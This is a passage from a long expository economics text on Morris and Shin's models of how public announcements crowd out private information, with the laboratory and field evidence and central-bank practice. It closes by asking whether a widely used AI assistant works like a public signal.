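As n grows, the second term shrinks toward zero while the first stays the same. The principal wants people to give their private signals a weight of nβ/(α + nβ), which approaches 1 as the population grows.

With the shopkeepers' figures of α = 1 and β = 0.25, a lone shopkeeper should give her invoices one-fifth of the weight. For the average of 100 shops, the best weight on invoices is 0.96, which gives an expected squared error of 0.04. If r is one half, the shopkeepers give their invoices a weight of one-ninth, and the error of the average is 0.79. If they had no wish to match one another and used the weight of one-fifth, the error would still be 0.64. Their average would be a poor guide to costs even though each shopkeeper used her information well for her own purposes.

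Morris and Shin warn that this example relies on private errors being independent. Any error that the shops share remains in the average, however many shops there are. If that shared part has a variance of 1, as the forecast's error does, the principal of a very large group would want people to weight the two signals equally.

### What an observer can recover

A poor average can still be a useful source of information if an observer can correct it. The arithmetic that follows uses Morris and Shin's formula for the public weight, but the calculation is not theirs.

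Suppose the bank forecasts a cost increase of 2 percent and the true increase is 3 percent. Shops that give the forecast a weight of 8/9 raise their prices by 2.11 percent on average. A bank that took this as independent evidence would think its forecast almost exactly right. In a large population, though, the average action is wy + (1 − w)θ, which equals θ + wη, where η is the error in the announcement. A bank that knows both y and w can subtract the public part and divide by what is left:

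θ = (ā − wy) / (1 − w)

Here the announcer subtracts 1.78 from 2.11, divides the result by 1/9 and gets 3 percent. It loses no information, even though the shops based nearly all of their decision on the forecast.

The correction works less well if the bank sees the average imperfectly. If the price index is off by 0.1 of a point, dividing by 1/9 turns that into an error of 0.9 of a point. In general, if the bank observes the average with precision γ, it recovers θ with precision γ(1 − w)². The table shows how much of γ remains when α and β are both 1.

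| Situation | Public weight (w) | Share of precision that remains |
|---|---|---|
| No announcement | 0 | 1 |
| Announcement, r = 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Announcement, r = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Announcement, r = 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.04 |

Raising r from 0 to 0.75 cuts the remaining precision by a factor of 6.25. If the noise comes from independent errors in individual reports, surveying 6.25 times as many people can offset this loss. A larger survey does not help with an error in the index itself.

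Sampling error in the private signals does not do the same damage. If the bank surveys only some of the shops, the errors in their invoices don't quite cancel. But the shops have already multiplied what they learned from their invoices, errors included, by 1 − w. When the bank divides by 1 − w, the errors return to their original size.

If the bank misjudges w, surveying more people won't correct the resulting error. Suppose it thinks people give its announcement a weight of 0.5 when they really give it 0.8. It subtracts too little, and its estimate of the state is off by 0.6η. This error has the same sign as the error in the announcement, so the survey seems to confirm the announcement. If the bank assumes 0.8 when the true weight is 0.5, it subtracts too much, and its estimate is off by −1.5η. To get w right, the bank has to know how strongly people want to match one another and how good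 their private information is, and economists know little about either. Any organization that both informs people and surveys them faces the same difficulty, including the developer of a widely used AI system.

As Morris and Shin point out, signal value is lost even when r is zero, so Svensson's condition does not limit this loss. Under that condition, reasonably precise announcements are acceptable, but here greater precision makes the loss larger. With r = 0 and an announcement eight times as precise as a private signal, only 1/81 of γ remains.

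But a bank with such good information of its own needs the signal less. Suppose β and γ are both 1 and r is 0. If the bank's own reading has a precision of 8, publishing lowers the total precision of its information about the state from 9 to about 8. If its reading has a precision of 1, publishing lowers the total from 2 to 1.25, a much larger proportional loss.

### A bank that watches year after year

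In Morris and Shin's 2005 model, a bank estimates a state θ that changes each period by a random amount with variance 1. Each period, new people receive private signals, and the bank observes the previous period's average action with some noise. The bank either discloses its estimate or keeps it private. Without disclosure, people have only their private signals, so the average action equals θ and the bank observes θ plus noise. Disclosure lowers the precision of each new observation from γ to γ(1 − w)², as in the calculation above.

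Solving Morris and Shin's equations for β = 1 gives the long-run precision of the bank's estimate. They plotted r = 0.85, which they took from a model of firms' pricing. The column for r = 0 is added for comparison. Precision cannot exceed 1 in this model, because the bank always learns about the state one period late.

| Variance of the noise in the bank's reading | No disclosure | Disclosure, r = 0 | Disclosure, r = 0.85 |
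|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.37 |

When the bank's reading is nearly free of noise and people don't try to match one another, disclosure barely raises the bank's average squared error. When r is 0.85 and the noise has a variance of 0.1, disclosure nearly doubles it. These figures include a feedback effect. When the bank's estimate is more precise today, people rely on it more, so the bank learns less from their actions tomorrow.

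The disclosing bank in this model knows w and corrects for it. Morris and Shin note that a bank that started to disclose but kept its old forecasting method would do worse, because disclosure changes what the bank can infer from people's actions. They compare this with the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas's warning that statistical relationships can change when policy does.

The model also omits two benefits of announcing the bank's estimate. People who hear it make better-informed decisions, and a bank that influences expectations has more power over the economy. Morris and Shin did not weigh these benefits against the loss of signal value, leaving that to later work.

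### Promising to follow the market

Besides publishing forecasts, many central banks give forward guidance, telling markets how they expect to set future policy. In *Central Bank Forward Guidance and the Signal Value of Market Prices*, Morris and Shin (2018) study a bank that commits to a rule linking its policy to what it observes. They call the resulting difficulty the "reflection problem", after a remark by Paul Samuelson, who compared a central bank that watches markets to a monkey seeing a mirror for the first time and reacting to its own image.

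The bank in this model wants its policy to match the state. It gives market prices, represented by traders' average action, a weight of q. The remaining 1 − q goes to evidence of its own, such as an unpublished survey with precision γ. Traders see private signals and a public one, which here is not the bank's announcement but a conventional wisdom that has taken hold among them. They want to match the bank's policy, with a weight of m, and the state, with a weight of 1 − m. Each trader's best action is then

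a = (1 − mq)E(θ) + mqE(ā)

This is the shopkeepers' rule with mq in place of r. The 2002 model assumed that people wanted to match one another. Here, traders try to anticipate a bank that follows traders, so they end up trying to anticipate each other. The more closely the bank follows prices, the more weight traders give to the conventional wisdom, and the less the bank can learn from prices.

Morris and Shin work through a case with m, α and γ equal to 1 and β equal to 2. They calculate that the best weight on market prices is 0.63 for a bank that can commit in advance. The table adds the bank's expected squared error at several weights.

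| Weight on market prices (q) | Traders' weight on conventional wisdom | Bank's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

A bank that cannot commit chooses the weight of 0.71. Once traders have acted, the information in prices is fixed, so the bank is tempted to rely on it a little more than it would have promised to. Traders foresee this and put less of their own information into prices. A bank would choose the weight of 0.90 if it studied how informative prices had been before it began to follow them and assumed they would stay as informative. Its error would be about twice the lowest achievable. A bank that relied on prices alone would do no better than one that ignored them.

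These results depend on the bank's inability to take the conventional wisdom into account. Morris and Shin show that if the bank could observe the public signal and include it in its rule, it could bring its error almost to zero by giving prices a weight above 1 and the public signal a negative weight, which is the subtraction described above. They consider this unrealistic because market narratives come and go faster than policy can respond. That defense is fair when the public signal is a fashionable story about the economy, but weaker when the signal is the bank's own forecast, since the bank knows exactly what it published, although it still has to estimate how much weight people gave it.

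The same circularity can arise outside monetary policy. Philip Bond and Itay Goldstein studied a government that uses market prices to decide whether to bail out a financial firm. If investors expect a low share price to bring a rescue, the price reveals less about how the firm would do without one.

### Inflation swaps

Shin (2017) used inflation swaps as a real example in *Can central banks talk too much?*, a speech at a European Central Bank conference in Frankfurt. In an inflation swap, one party pays a fixed rate every year and receives a payment that depends on actual inflation. A pension fund whose costs rise with inflation might use one to protect itself. Central banks watch the fixed rate because it roughly shows the inflation the market expects. Shin reported that swap rates had begun to move in lockstep with nominal bond yields, which are not adjusted for inflation. According to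 the 2018 paper, this was especially so after 2014.

Some of that movement is normal, since investors demand a higher nominal yield when they expect more inflation. But if the swap rate and the bond yield always move together, the swap rate adds little information. Morris and Shin suggest that forward guidance may be partly responsible. If a central bank signals that it is watching the swap rate, traders will take a fall in that rate as a sign that policy will ease. They will then buy bonds, which pushes yields down. Their response may be so strong that the bank never has to act.

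Morris and Shin offer this only as one possible explanation. They also suggest that as bond yields fell, investors who wanted bond-like income may have turned to the fixed payments that swaps provide, which would tie the two rates together even without guidance. In an earlier speech, *How much should we read into shifts in long-dated yields?*, Shin (2017) argued that very low long-term yields in Europe in mid-2016 may have reflected investors' short-term risk management as much as pessimism about the distant future. Prices would then also be a poor guide to what people expect, but central-bank statements need not be the cause. The swap market therefore shows that a price can lose its value as a signal, but not how much of that loss comes from the bank's own statements.

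### When people learn from one another's prices

In the models so far, the observer loses information, while people who hear the announcement know more about the state than before. In *Learning from Prices*, Amador and Weill (2008) use a model where nobody wants to match anyone else, and show that the people who hear the announcement can end up knowing less too.

Households in many separate places decide how much to work before they know θ, here the cost of producing goods. Each household has a private signal of that cost and can see prices everywhere. High prices may mean that production is costly, or only that there is more money in circulation. A household's own cash gives it a private clue about the money supply, so it can partly correct prices for the effect of money and estimate θ better. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how much other households let their private signals influence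 their prices.

Write αₘ and βₘ for the precision of public and private information about the money supply. A household's total precision about θ is then

α + β + (1 − w)²(αₘ + βₘ)

The last term is what a household learns from prices. A public announcement about θ raises α, but it also raises w, which makes prices less informative. Each household's private reading of prices is then weaker, so it relies even more on the announcement, which makes prices even less informative. Amador and Weill prove that this amplification is necessary for a net loss. If households had no private information about money (βₘ = 0), announcements would always leave them better informed.

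The next table solves the model for β = 1, αₘ = 1 and βₘ = 16, which are round numbers for illustration.

| Public precision about θ (α) | Weight on private information (1 − w) | Precision learned from prices | Total precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 15.2 | 16.2 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 13.3 | 15.3 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 3.4 | 9.4 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.3 | 9.3 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 17.1 |

An announcement with a precision of 5 leaves households with little more than half the knowledge they would have without one. Only a very precise announcement makes up for the information households no longer get from prices. In this model, welfare increases with total precision, which explains the conclusion of the published version, Amador and Weill (2010), that the best policy is always to release either everything or nothing.

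More public information does harm when 1 − w exceeds the square root of β/βₘ. Since 1 − w cannot exceed 1, this can happen only if people have better private information about money than about θ. When βₘ is more than 27 times β, the model can also have several equilibria, some with informative prices and some without. A small announcement can then cause a sudden drop in what people know.

The model's most questionable assumption is that people have private clues about the money supply, because money-supply figures are public. Amador and Weill reply that statisticians later revise those figures, and that the amount of money that matters for prices also depends on credit conditions that nobody observes directly. One advantage of their theory is that it is simple to test. If it is right, publishing statistics should sometimes make forecasts less accurate, and checking this requires no assumption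 about how much people value matching each other's actions.

Bikhchandani and colleagues find that this kind of loss can also occur without markets, in models of herding where people learn from what others did before them. A public disclosure can lead people to disregard their private signals sooner, so average welfare can fall even though everyone started with more information. As in Amador and Weill's model, a sufficiently accurate disclosure avoids the problem.

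### Guidance and other data

The comments published with Morris and Shin's 2005 paper were skeptical. Benjamin Friedman objected that a central bank does more than give opinions. He compared it to a wealthy property developer who announces which parts of a town she may build on. Buyers should give her statement more weight than their own hunches because she can make it come true. Likewise, a central bank's statement about what it will do should crowd out private guesses. Keeping an inflation target secret would not restore the information the bank loses this way, because long-term expectations would then mostly reflect guesses about the target.

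Christopher Sims similarly distinguished between what a central bank says about its own policy and what it says about the rest of the economy. The bank has to set policy anyway, and hiding that policy only adds to people's uncertainty. Morris and Shin's argument is much stronger for the bank's view of the economy, because other people have information about the economy that the bank lacks. The two are hard to separate in practice. Alan Blinder, who agreed that openness about policy is valuable, pointed out that a bank can hardly predict its own interest rates without revealing its economic forecast.

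Markets do need some guidance, since a one-year interest rate depends on 365 overnight rates and, as Blinder noted, the central bank sets only today's. How much they need has become a live question again because Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chair, has been pushing to scale back its communication. According to the consultancy Capital Economics, investors struggled with mixed messages from one Federal Reserve policy meeting under him. They expected fewer rate rises in the near term but sold longer-dated bonds, as if they feared more inflation later. That episode is evidence against confusing guidance, but not necessarily against less guidance.

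Whether a central bank can do without the signal in prices depends on what other data it has. Edmund Phelps recalled that falling US inflation in the late 1990s had helped persuade him that the economy could sustain lower unemployment than before. He argued that a credible inflation target would have kept inflation steady and so removed this evidence. Sims answered that the Federal Reserve would have had to set surprisingly low interest rates to keep inflation on target, which would have revealed the same thing. His answer works for a central bank that notices how far it has to move rates to hit its target. Blinder doubted that much information would be lost if the Federal Reserve said more, because companies such as Boeing and Wal-Mart would still study their own markets just as closely.

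The evidence in the 2005 paper does not show that central banks had lost information. Morris and Shin cite a study which found that forecasts of inflation six to ten years ahead no longer followed actual inflation in five countries with inflation targets, but still did in the United States and the euro area. They remark that expectations this well anchored are also uninformative. Sims replied that forecasters in those countries expected stable inflation and were right. Morris and Shin also pointed to worsening forecasts at central banks. Sims read the most recent study, by Peter Tulip, as showing that the Federal Reserve's forecasts for the coming year had improved, and that the decline in the accuracy of its forecasts two years ahead was not statistically significant.

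The single bank that Morris and Shin examined most closely was the Bank of England in 2005. Between its May and August reports, the Bank cut its estimate of growth early that year so sharply that the new figure lay at the edge of the range it had thought likely. Its policy committee then voted five to four to lower interest rates, while the minority preferred to wait for more data. Official statistics and business surveys disagreed about the state of the economy, particularly in services. Morris and Shin thought that firms answering the surveys might be repeating the conventional wisdom, while Sims attributed the disagreement to the difficulty of measuring services.

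If Morris and Shin were right about the surveys, some of a bank's other data would have the same weakness as prices. A firm's opinion of business conditions may rely heavily on the bank's reports. Its payroll and sales records show what it has done, so they are a better check on the bank's forecast.

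## Experiments, field evidence and central-bank practice

An outsider can't tell how much weight a firm gave to a central bank's forecast, because the outsider doesn't know what else the firm knew. Experimenters provide both the public and private signals, know how precise each one is, and set the coordination weight through the payoffs, so they can work out from participants' choices how much weight they gave the public signal.

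### Two hints about one number

*Measuring agents’ reaction to private and public information* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2013) turned Morris and Shin's model into a two-player game. A computer drew a number between 50 and 450 and gave each player two hints about it, each within 10 of the true value. One hint was shared by both players, who knew it was shared, and the other was private. The hints were equally precise, so a player who only wanted to estimate the number would weight them equally.

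Each player then chose a number and lost points for missing the true number and for differing from her partner. At r = 0.25, her payoff was 400, minus three times the squared distance from the true number, minus the squared distance from her partner's choice. In the instructions' example, the shared hint is 420.1, the private hint is 410.0 and the player chooses 415.2. If the true number is 419.4 and her partner chooses 413.7, she earns 344.83 points.

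Most participants were students in Strasbourg, who played the main stage for 20 or 30 rounds with a new random partner each time. The table shows the average weights on the public signal in the second half of the rounds, from Cornand and Heinemann (2015), *Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information*. An earlier version of the study, Cornand and Heinemann (2010), *Measuring Agents’ Reaction to Private and Public Information*, covers 288 people and does not include the games with r = 0.75.

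| Coordination weight (r) | Bayesian weight | Observed public weight | Equilibrium weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

People overreact to the public signal, and more so as r rises, but less than the theory predicts. The observed shift away from the Bayesian weight is about a third of the predicted one at r = 0.5 and about half at r = 0.75. Practice did not bring people closer to equilibrium when r was 0.25 or 0.5, but earlier experience with a different game did make a difference at r = 0.5. Players who had played a game of pure matching with both hints began with a public weight of 0.59, compared with 0.52 for those who had played it with only one hint.

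In the pure matching game (r = 1), the true number is irrelevant, and two players who both name the shared hint earn the maximum of 100 points. Most pairs still let their private hints influence them. Players in groups that saw only the shared hint averaged 92 points. Groups that saw both hints averaged 77 if they played this game early in the session and 88 if they played it at the end, so inexperience explains part of the early groups' shortfall.

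### How many steps ahead people think

Cornand and Heinemann explain the weaker reaction by limited depth of reasoning. A level-1 player ignores her partner and chooses her own best estimate of the state. A level-2 player assumes that her partner is at level 1 and chooses the best response. A level-3 player assumes that her partner is at level 2, and so on. Infinitely many steps of this reasoning lead to the equilibrium. The shopkeeper who moved from 3 percent to 2.6 percent because she expected others to charge what they estimated was reasoning at level 2.

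In the two-player game with equally precise hints, level-2 reasoning gives weights on the public hint of 0.56, 0.63 and 0.69 at r = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The observed average weights are slightly lower at each value of r.

Another possible explanation is that people don't realize how much a shared hint reveals about what others think. To test this, the experimenters asked players to guess their partner's estimate of the number. The partner should give equal weight to the shared hint and a private hint. The player can't see that private hint, so her best guess of it is her own estimate of the number, which should also give the shared hint half the weight. A correct guess of the partner's estimate therefore gives the shared hint a weight of 0.75. Players who answered near the start of the session gave it 0.57, and those who answered at the end gave it 0.72.

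Cornand and Heinemann then calculated how people who made this mistake, but otherwise reasoned without limit, would play at r = 0.5. For the groups that answered early, the calculated public weights average 0.59, compared with an equilibrium weight of 0.67 and an actual weight of 0.54. The mistake therefore accounts for a little over half of the shortfall in these groups, but almost none of it in the groups that answered at the end. The published abstract nevertheless attributes the low weights to this mistake, while the working paper treats it as only part of the explanation.

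Players also varied widely around these averages. At r = 0.75, about 22 percent of players split the weight evenly, and another 22 percent fell between an even split and level 2. Only 8 percent were close to level 2. About 24 percent gave the shared hint more weight than in equilibrium, and half of these ignored their private hint completely.

### Shallow reasoning and welfare

If everyone reasons at level 2, the average squared miss in Morris and Shin's model is

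1/(α + β) + r²αβ/(α + β)³

As before, the first term is the unavoidable error and the second is the loss from overreaction. Cornand and Heinemann prove that the total always falls as the announcement becomes more precise, and that this also holds for any mixture of level-1 and level-2 people. Level-2 people give the announcement extra weight, but they don't allow for others doing the same, so their overreaction stays too small to outweigh the benefit of better information.

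The next table gives the average squared miss at each depth of reasoning for the earlier case of β = 1 and r = 0.75. Without an announcement, it is 1.

| Precision of announcement (α) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

With one more step of reasoning, at level 3, the harm returns in a milder form. The announcement can then be worse than silence only if private signals are more than 1.6 times as precise as the announcement.

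Real groups contain different types of players, and if everyone else reasons at level 1 or above, even a small share of equilibrium players can make extra precision harmful. Cornand and Heinemann therefore repeated the calculation with the mixture of players they had observed and found that a more precise announcement always raised welfare. This result depends largely on players whose weights fit no level of reasoning. When they removed those players, greater precision again did some harm, at r above 0.75 and with private signals more than 20 times as precise as the announcement.

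An announcement can be worse than silence even if improving it always helps. In the r = 0.75 games, one player in eight simply followed the shared hint. If one person in eight did the same with an announcement that had a precision of 1/8, each of them would have an average squared miss of 8. That alone would add 1 to the group's average, as much as the entire average loss under silence. Improving such an announcement would help a great deal because these people would follow it whatever its quality. They might ignore it if they knew how poor it was, but this experiment can't show whether they would, because its two hints were equally good.

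Limited reasoning also changes the results when society benefits from matching. Michael Woodford's welfare measure adds up people's losses from missing the state and from differing from one another. By that measure, the loss is 0.25 when r = 0.75, α = 1 and people have no private signals. Private signals with a precision of 1 reduce the loss to 0.23 in equilibrium, but raise it to 0.29 if people reason at level 2, because they then rely too much on these signals to match each other well. Cornand and Heinemann find that better private information can do harm in this way when r is above about 0.6 and private signals are less than three times as precise as the announcement.

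### When the announcement is the weaker signal

Baeriswyl and Cornand (2011), in *Reducing overreaction to central banks' disclosures*, included a case in which the public signal was less precise than the private signals. They put 126 participants into 18 groups of seven and set r at 0.85. Private signals were wrong by up to 10. The public signal was wrong by up to 10 in twelve groups and by up to 15 in the other six.

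When the two hints were equally precise, players gave the public one an average weight of 0.68, compared with 0.87 in equilibrium. When the public hint was less precise, its weight averaged 0.74, although the equilibrium weight fell to 0.82. Baeriswyl and Cornand put the weight justified by the evidence alone at 0.40 in that case. They found no statistically significant effect of precision on the public weight, but warn that their design may have been unable to detect one because r was so high and all comparisons were between groups.

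These averages let us estimate how far people were from the true number. A player who relied only on her private hint would have an average squared error of 33. Giving the poorer public hint a weight of 0.74 raises that error to about 44, so she would have been closer to the truth without it. At level 2 she would have given it a weight of 0.60, and her error would have been just under 33. The harm that Morris and Shin predicted therefore appears in the laboratory, but only when r is high and the public hint is clearly weaker than the private one.

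A later experiment by the same pair, described by Cornand and Heinemann, suggests why people didn't discount the poorer hint. Participants chose actions and also estimated the true number. They gave the more precise hint more weight, but not enough. People therefore overrate the public hint as evidence when it is the less precise one, and their wish to match others adds to the error. In one treatment, the two tendencies together produced behavior that looked the same as the equilibrium. Limited reasoning thus protects people less when the public hint is the poorer one, which is when they most need protection.

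Alfarano, Camacho and Morone (2011) added an imperfect public signal to a laboratory asset market, with rating agencies in mind. They concluded that the signal may drive the market price if traders' private information is poor. Traders with poor information of their own have good reason to follow a public signal, so its dominance does not by itself amount to overreaction.

### Telling fewer people

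If the trouble comes from everyone knowing that everyone has heard the announcement, a central bank could tell only some of them. Economists call this partial publicity. In a 2008 model that Cornand and Heinemann restate, a share P of the population receives the public signal, and those who receive it give it a weight of

w = α / (α + (1 − rP)β)

This is the usual formula with rP in place of r. An informed person relies on the announcement less because she knows that some of the people she wants to match haven't heard it. People who haven't heard it can't overreact at all. By Morris and Shin's measure of welfare, the best share to inform is

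P = (α + β) / (3rβ)

or everyone, if this comes to more than 1. The table again uses β = 1 and r = 0.75.

| Precision of announcement (α) | Best share to inform | Average squared miss at that share | Average squared miss if everyone hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Silence gives 1, so telling the right share of people is better than telling nobody, even if the announcement is imprecise. The bank should make its announcement as precise as it can and limit only the audience. Svensson's objection is weaker here because limiting the audience can help even when the announcement is more precise than a private signal. At r = 0.75, it helps until the announcement is 1.25 times as precise, though the gain is small near that point, as the last row shows.

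Limited reasoning considerably weakens the case for informing only part of the public. If people reason at level 2, the best share to inform is larger by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. At r = 0.75, the bank should then inform everyone once α/β is above 0.3. If the announcement is as precise as a private signal, the bank should inform everyone at any value of r.

### Telling everyone less clearly

A central bank can also address everyone in language vague enough that each listener interprets it slightly differently. Baeriswyl and Cornand model this by adding a separate error to each person's reading of the announcement. Nobody can then be sure what others have understood, so the announcement is less useful for predicting what they will do.

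They prove that the two methods are equivalent. Informing a share P of the population has the same effect on the average action, and on total welfare, as informing everyone with an added error whose variance is

[(1 − P)/P] × (1/α + 1/β)

For an announcement with a precision of 1/8, telling half the population is equivalent to telling everyone in terms so vague that their interpretations are typically three points away from the intended meaning. For an announcement as precise as a private signal, the best policy is to word it much more clearly, so that interpretations are typically off by only half a point.

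The same groups of seven tested both methods. In one 15-round game, five players saw the public hint and the other two had only their private hints. In another, all seven saw the public hint, each with their own error added. With equally accurate hints, the average weight on the public hint fell from 0.68 to 0.48 when only five players saw it, and to 0.50 when everyone saw a blurred version. In equilibrium it would have fallen from 0.87 to 0.50 in both cases.

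*Reducing Overreaction to Central Banks' Disclosures* (Baeriswyl and Cornand, 2014), the published version, reports that both methods reduce overreaction, but by less than theory predicts. The final weights were close to those predicted, but the starting weight was lower than predicted, so there was less overreaction to remove.

Putting less weight on the public signal is useful only if it brings people's actions closer to the state. The next table shows the average squared distance between actions and the state, estimated from the observed weights. The estimates are slightly too low because they are calculated as if all informed players in a game used the average weight.

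| What players saw | Equally good hints | Poorer public hint |
|---|---|---|
| Private hints only | 33 | 33 |
| Public hint shown to all seven | 19 | 44 |
| Public hint shown to five of seven | 23 | 38 |
| Blurred public hint shown to all | 23 | 35 |

When the public and private hints were equally good, both remedies made things worse. They would have helped in equilibrium, because the miss with full publicity would have been 26, but the players did not overreact strongly enough to justify taking information away from them. When the public hint was poorer, both remedies removed much of the harm, though private hints alone would still have been slightly better. A central bank that based its policy on the equilibrium would therefore restrict a good announcement too much and a poor one too little.

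### Leaks and fairness

Partial publicity is hard to maintain because, as Baeriswyl and Cornand point out, the press quickly passes on anything important that a central bank tells a small audience. Speeches come closest to it in practice, since they reach the people in the room first and usually get less coverage than a formal statement. However, reporters will cover a speech that contains real news.

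Informing only some people also seems unfair. Baeriswyl and Cornand calculated that, in equilibrium with equally good hints, an informed player would earn an average of 330 points a round, while a player left out would lose 29. With the blurred hint, everyone would expect to earn 244. In the experiment, the computer chose at random who was left out each round, so players shared the disadvantage. In a financial market, the same banks and funds might be informed every time and could trade at the expense of everyone else.

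Baeriswyl and Cornand prefer ambiguity for both reasons. They note that it comes easily to central bankers and quote Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, who said in 1987 that he had learned "to mumble with great incoherence". Laurence Meyer, a former Federal Reserve governor, complained that even a speech he had tried to make clear could produce ten different interpretations.

Ambiguity works only if listeners misunderstand the central bank in different ways. If most of them read the same news report or analyst's note, they adopt its interpretation and share any mistake in it, so the announcement is as public as a clear one would have been but less accurate.

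### Evidence from markets and lenders

Researchers studying real markets can't observe private signals, so they look for the effects of making information public. In one study cited by Cornand and Heinemann, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini examined firms that borrowed from several lenders. Making information about a firm public increased defaults on average, permanently reduced the firm's debt and left it borrowing from fewer lenders. This fits the idea that lenders respond partly to what they expect other lenders to do, since each has reason to withdraw before the rest. The study doesn't show that lenders gave too little weight to what they already knew about a borrower, or that they stopped investigating borrowers themselves.

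The other study, by Ehrmann and Fratzscher in 2007, used market reactions to statements by members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee to test predictions from Morris and Shin's theory. They argued that imprecise public information made the committee's later decisions harder to predict. This fits the theory, but committee members may speak less precisely when they are unsure what they will do. The decisions would then be hard to predict even if traders used all their own information well.

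Forward guidance also seems to have less effect than models imply. Baeriswyl, Boun My and Cornand (2019), in *Double Overreaction in Beauty-Contests With Information Acquisition*, start from a similar observation about how central banks' disclosures affect the real economy. The cause could be limited reasoning, inattention, or doubt that the bank will do what it says. A weak response to guidance therefore can't show how much of their own information people have set aside.

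To measure crowding out in the field, a researcher would need a record of what people knew before an announcement. The closest approach would be to survey firms about their own costs and orders, then ask for their forecasts both before and after the central bank published its own. This could show whether firms relied less on their own information after the announcement. To find out whether they also gathered less information, the researcher would have to follow them for longer and record how much they spent on research.

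### Less frequent figures

Australia's switch from monthly to quarterly trade figures, which Morris and Shin mention, avoids the problems of both remedies. Everybody gets the same clear figure at the same time. They wait longer for it, but it is more reliable.

Again, whether such a change helps depends on how people reason. Suppose each monthly figure is an independent reading of the same underlying balance, with a precision of 0.25, while β is 1 and r is 0.75. With monthly releases, total public precision is 0.25 after the first month, 0.5 after the second and 0.75 after the third. With a quarterly release, people have no public figure until the third month, when they receive all three readings together.

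| Average squared miss after | Monthly, equilibrium | Quarterly, equilibrium | Monthly, level 2 | Quarterly, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Second month | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Third month | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

In equilibrium the quarterly release is better, because it spares people the first noisy figure. If people reason at level 2, they can use even that figure without serious overreaction, so the quarterly release only deprives them of useful information. The Australian officials' worry that noisy figures were making markets volatile is consistent with the equilibrium case, but volatility alone doesn't prove that the figures did more harm than good, because prices will also move each month if traders learn something new each month.

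### Accountability and the Federal Reserve

Central banks also have a reason to publish that is unrelated to the precision of their forecasts. Baeriswyl and Cornand argue that an independent central bank in a democracy must be accountable and transparent, so it may find it politically impossible to withhold important information from part of the public. They connect this with the Federal Reserve's decision to begin holding press conferences in April 2011, when officials stressed fair and equal access to information.

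Accountability is a strong objection to partial publicity, but it also counts against the deliberate ambiguity that Baeriswyl and Cornand prefer. Citizens can't judge a central bank by its forecasts if every reader understands them differently. Delay is easier to defend. The Federal Reserve releases its staff forecasts after five years, which is too late for anyone to coordinate on them but still lets researchers check how accurate they were. However, forecasts that old are of little use to a legislature questioning officials about a recent decision.

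These results bear on Kevin Warsh's push for the Federal Reserve to say less. The experiments offer little support for withholding good forecasts because people might overreact to them. The Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts are about as accurate as those of professional forecasters, so they are far from the case in which the students would have done better without the public hint. The evidence is less reassuring about offhand remarks on matters where officials know less than their listeners, since participants gave a poor public hint as much weight as a good one.

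A separate argument for saying less is that a central bank could then learn more from markets, and the laboratory weights suggest how much it might regain. In equilibrium, with equally precise signals and r = 0.75, an observer who corrects for the announcement keeps 4 percent of the precision of what it learns from the average action. At the weight the students used, it keeps about 12 percent. Limited reasoning therefore reduces the loss of precision, but most of the loss remains.

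If the Federal Reserve does cut back, economists can check whether market prices become better at predicting economic data that the bank did not already have. They will need to separate this effect from that of the added policy uncertainty Sims warned of.

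## Whether a widely used AI acts as a public signal

In Morris and Shin's model, everyone hears the announcement, its error misleads them all in the same direction, and everyone knows that the others have heard it. An AI assistant with a billion users gives similar answers to similar questions, but people consult it in private, so a user may not know what it has told anyone else. Its answers are closer to private signals with a shared error, so only part of the theory applies to them.

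### Who asks, and about what

In September 2026, OpenAI said 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the Russian news report *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (ПРАЙМ, 2026). Google's Gemini had 950 million monthly users in July, according to *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (PYMNTS, 2026), and many people presumably use both.

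These users don't form a single audience, though, because they ask ChatGPT about countless different things, whereas every shopkeeper reads the same inflation forecast. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts practical guidance at about 29 percent of use and reports that information-seeking has grown from 14 to 24 percent. Only 1.9 percent of conversations concern relationships, feelings and personal reflection, according to Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds*, but at 2.5 billion messages a day that would still be nearly 50 million.

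In more recent figures from OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), the leading uses are guidance, writing and information-seeking. Outside work, people mostly ask for information or clarification. An AI's answer would resemble an announcement if many people asked about the same thing at the same time, but these categories are too broad to show how many do.

### How alike the answers are

A great many people use the same model. According to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*, OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for everyone on its Free and Go plans. Two people who ask it the same question will still get different wording, because language models generate words partly at random.

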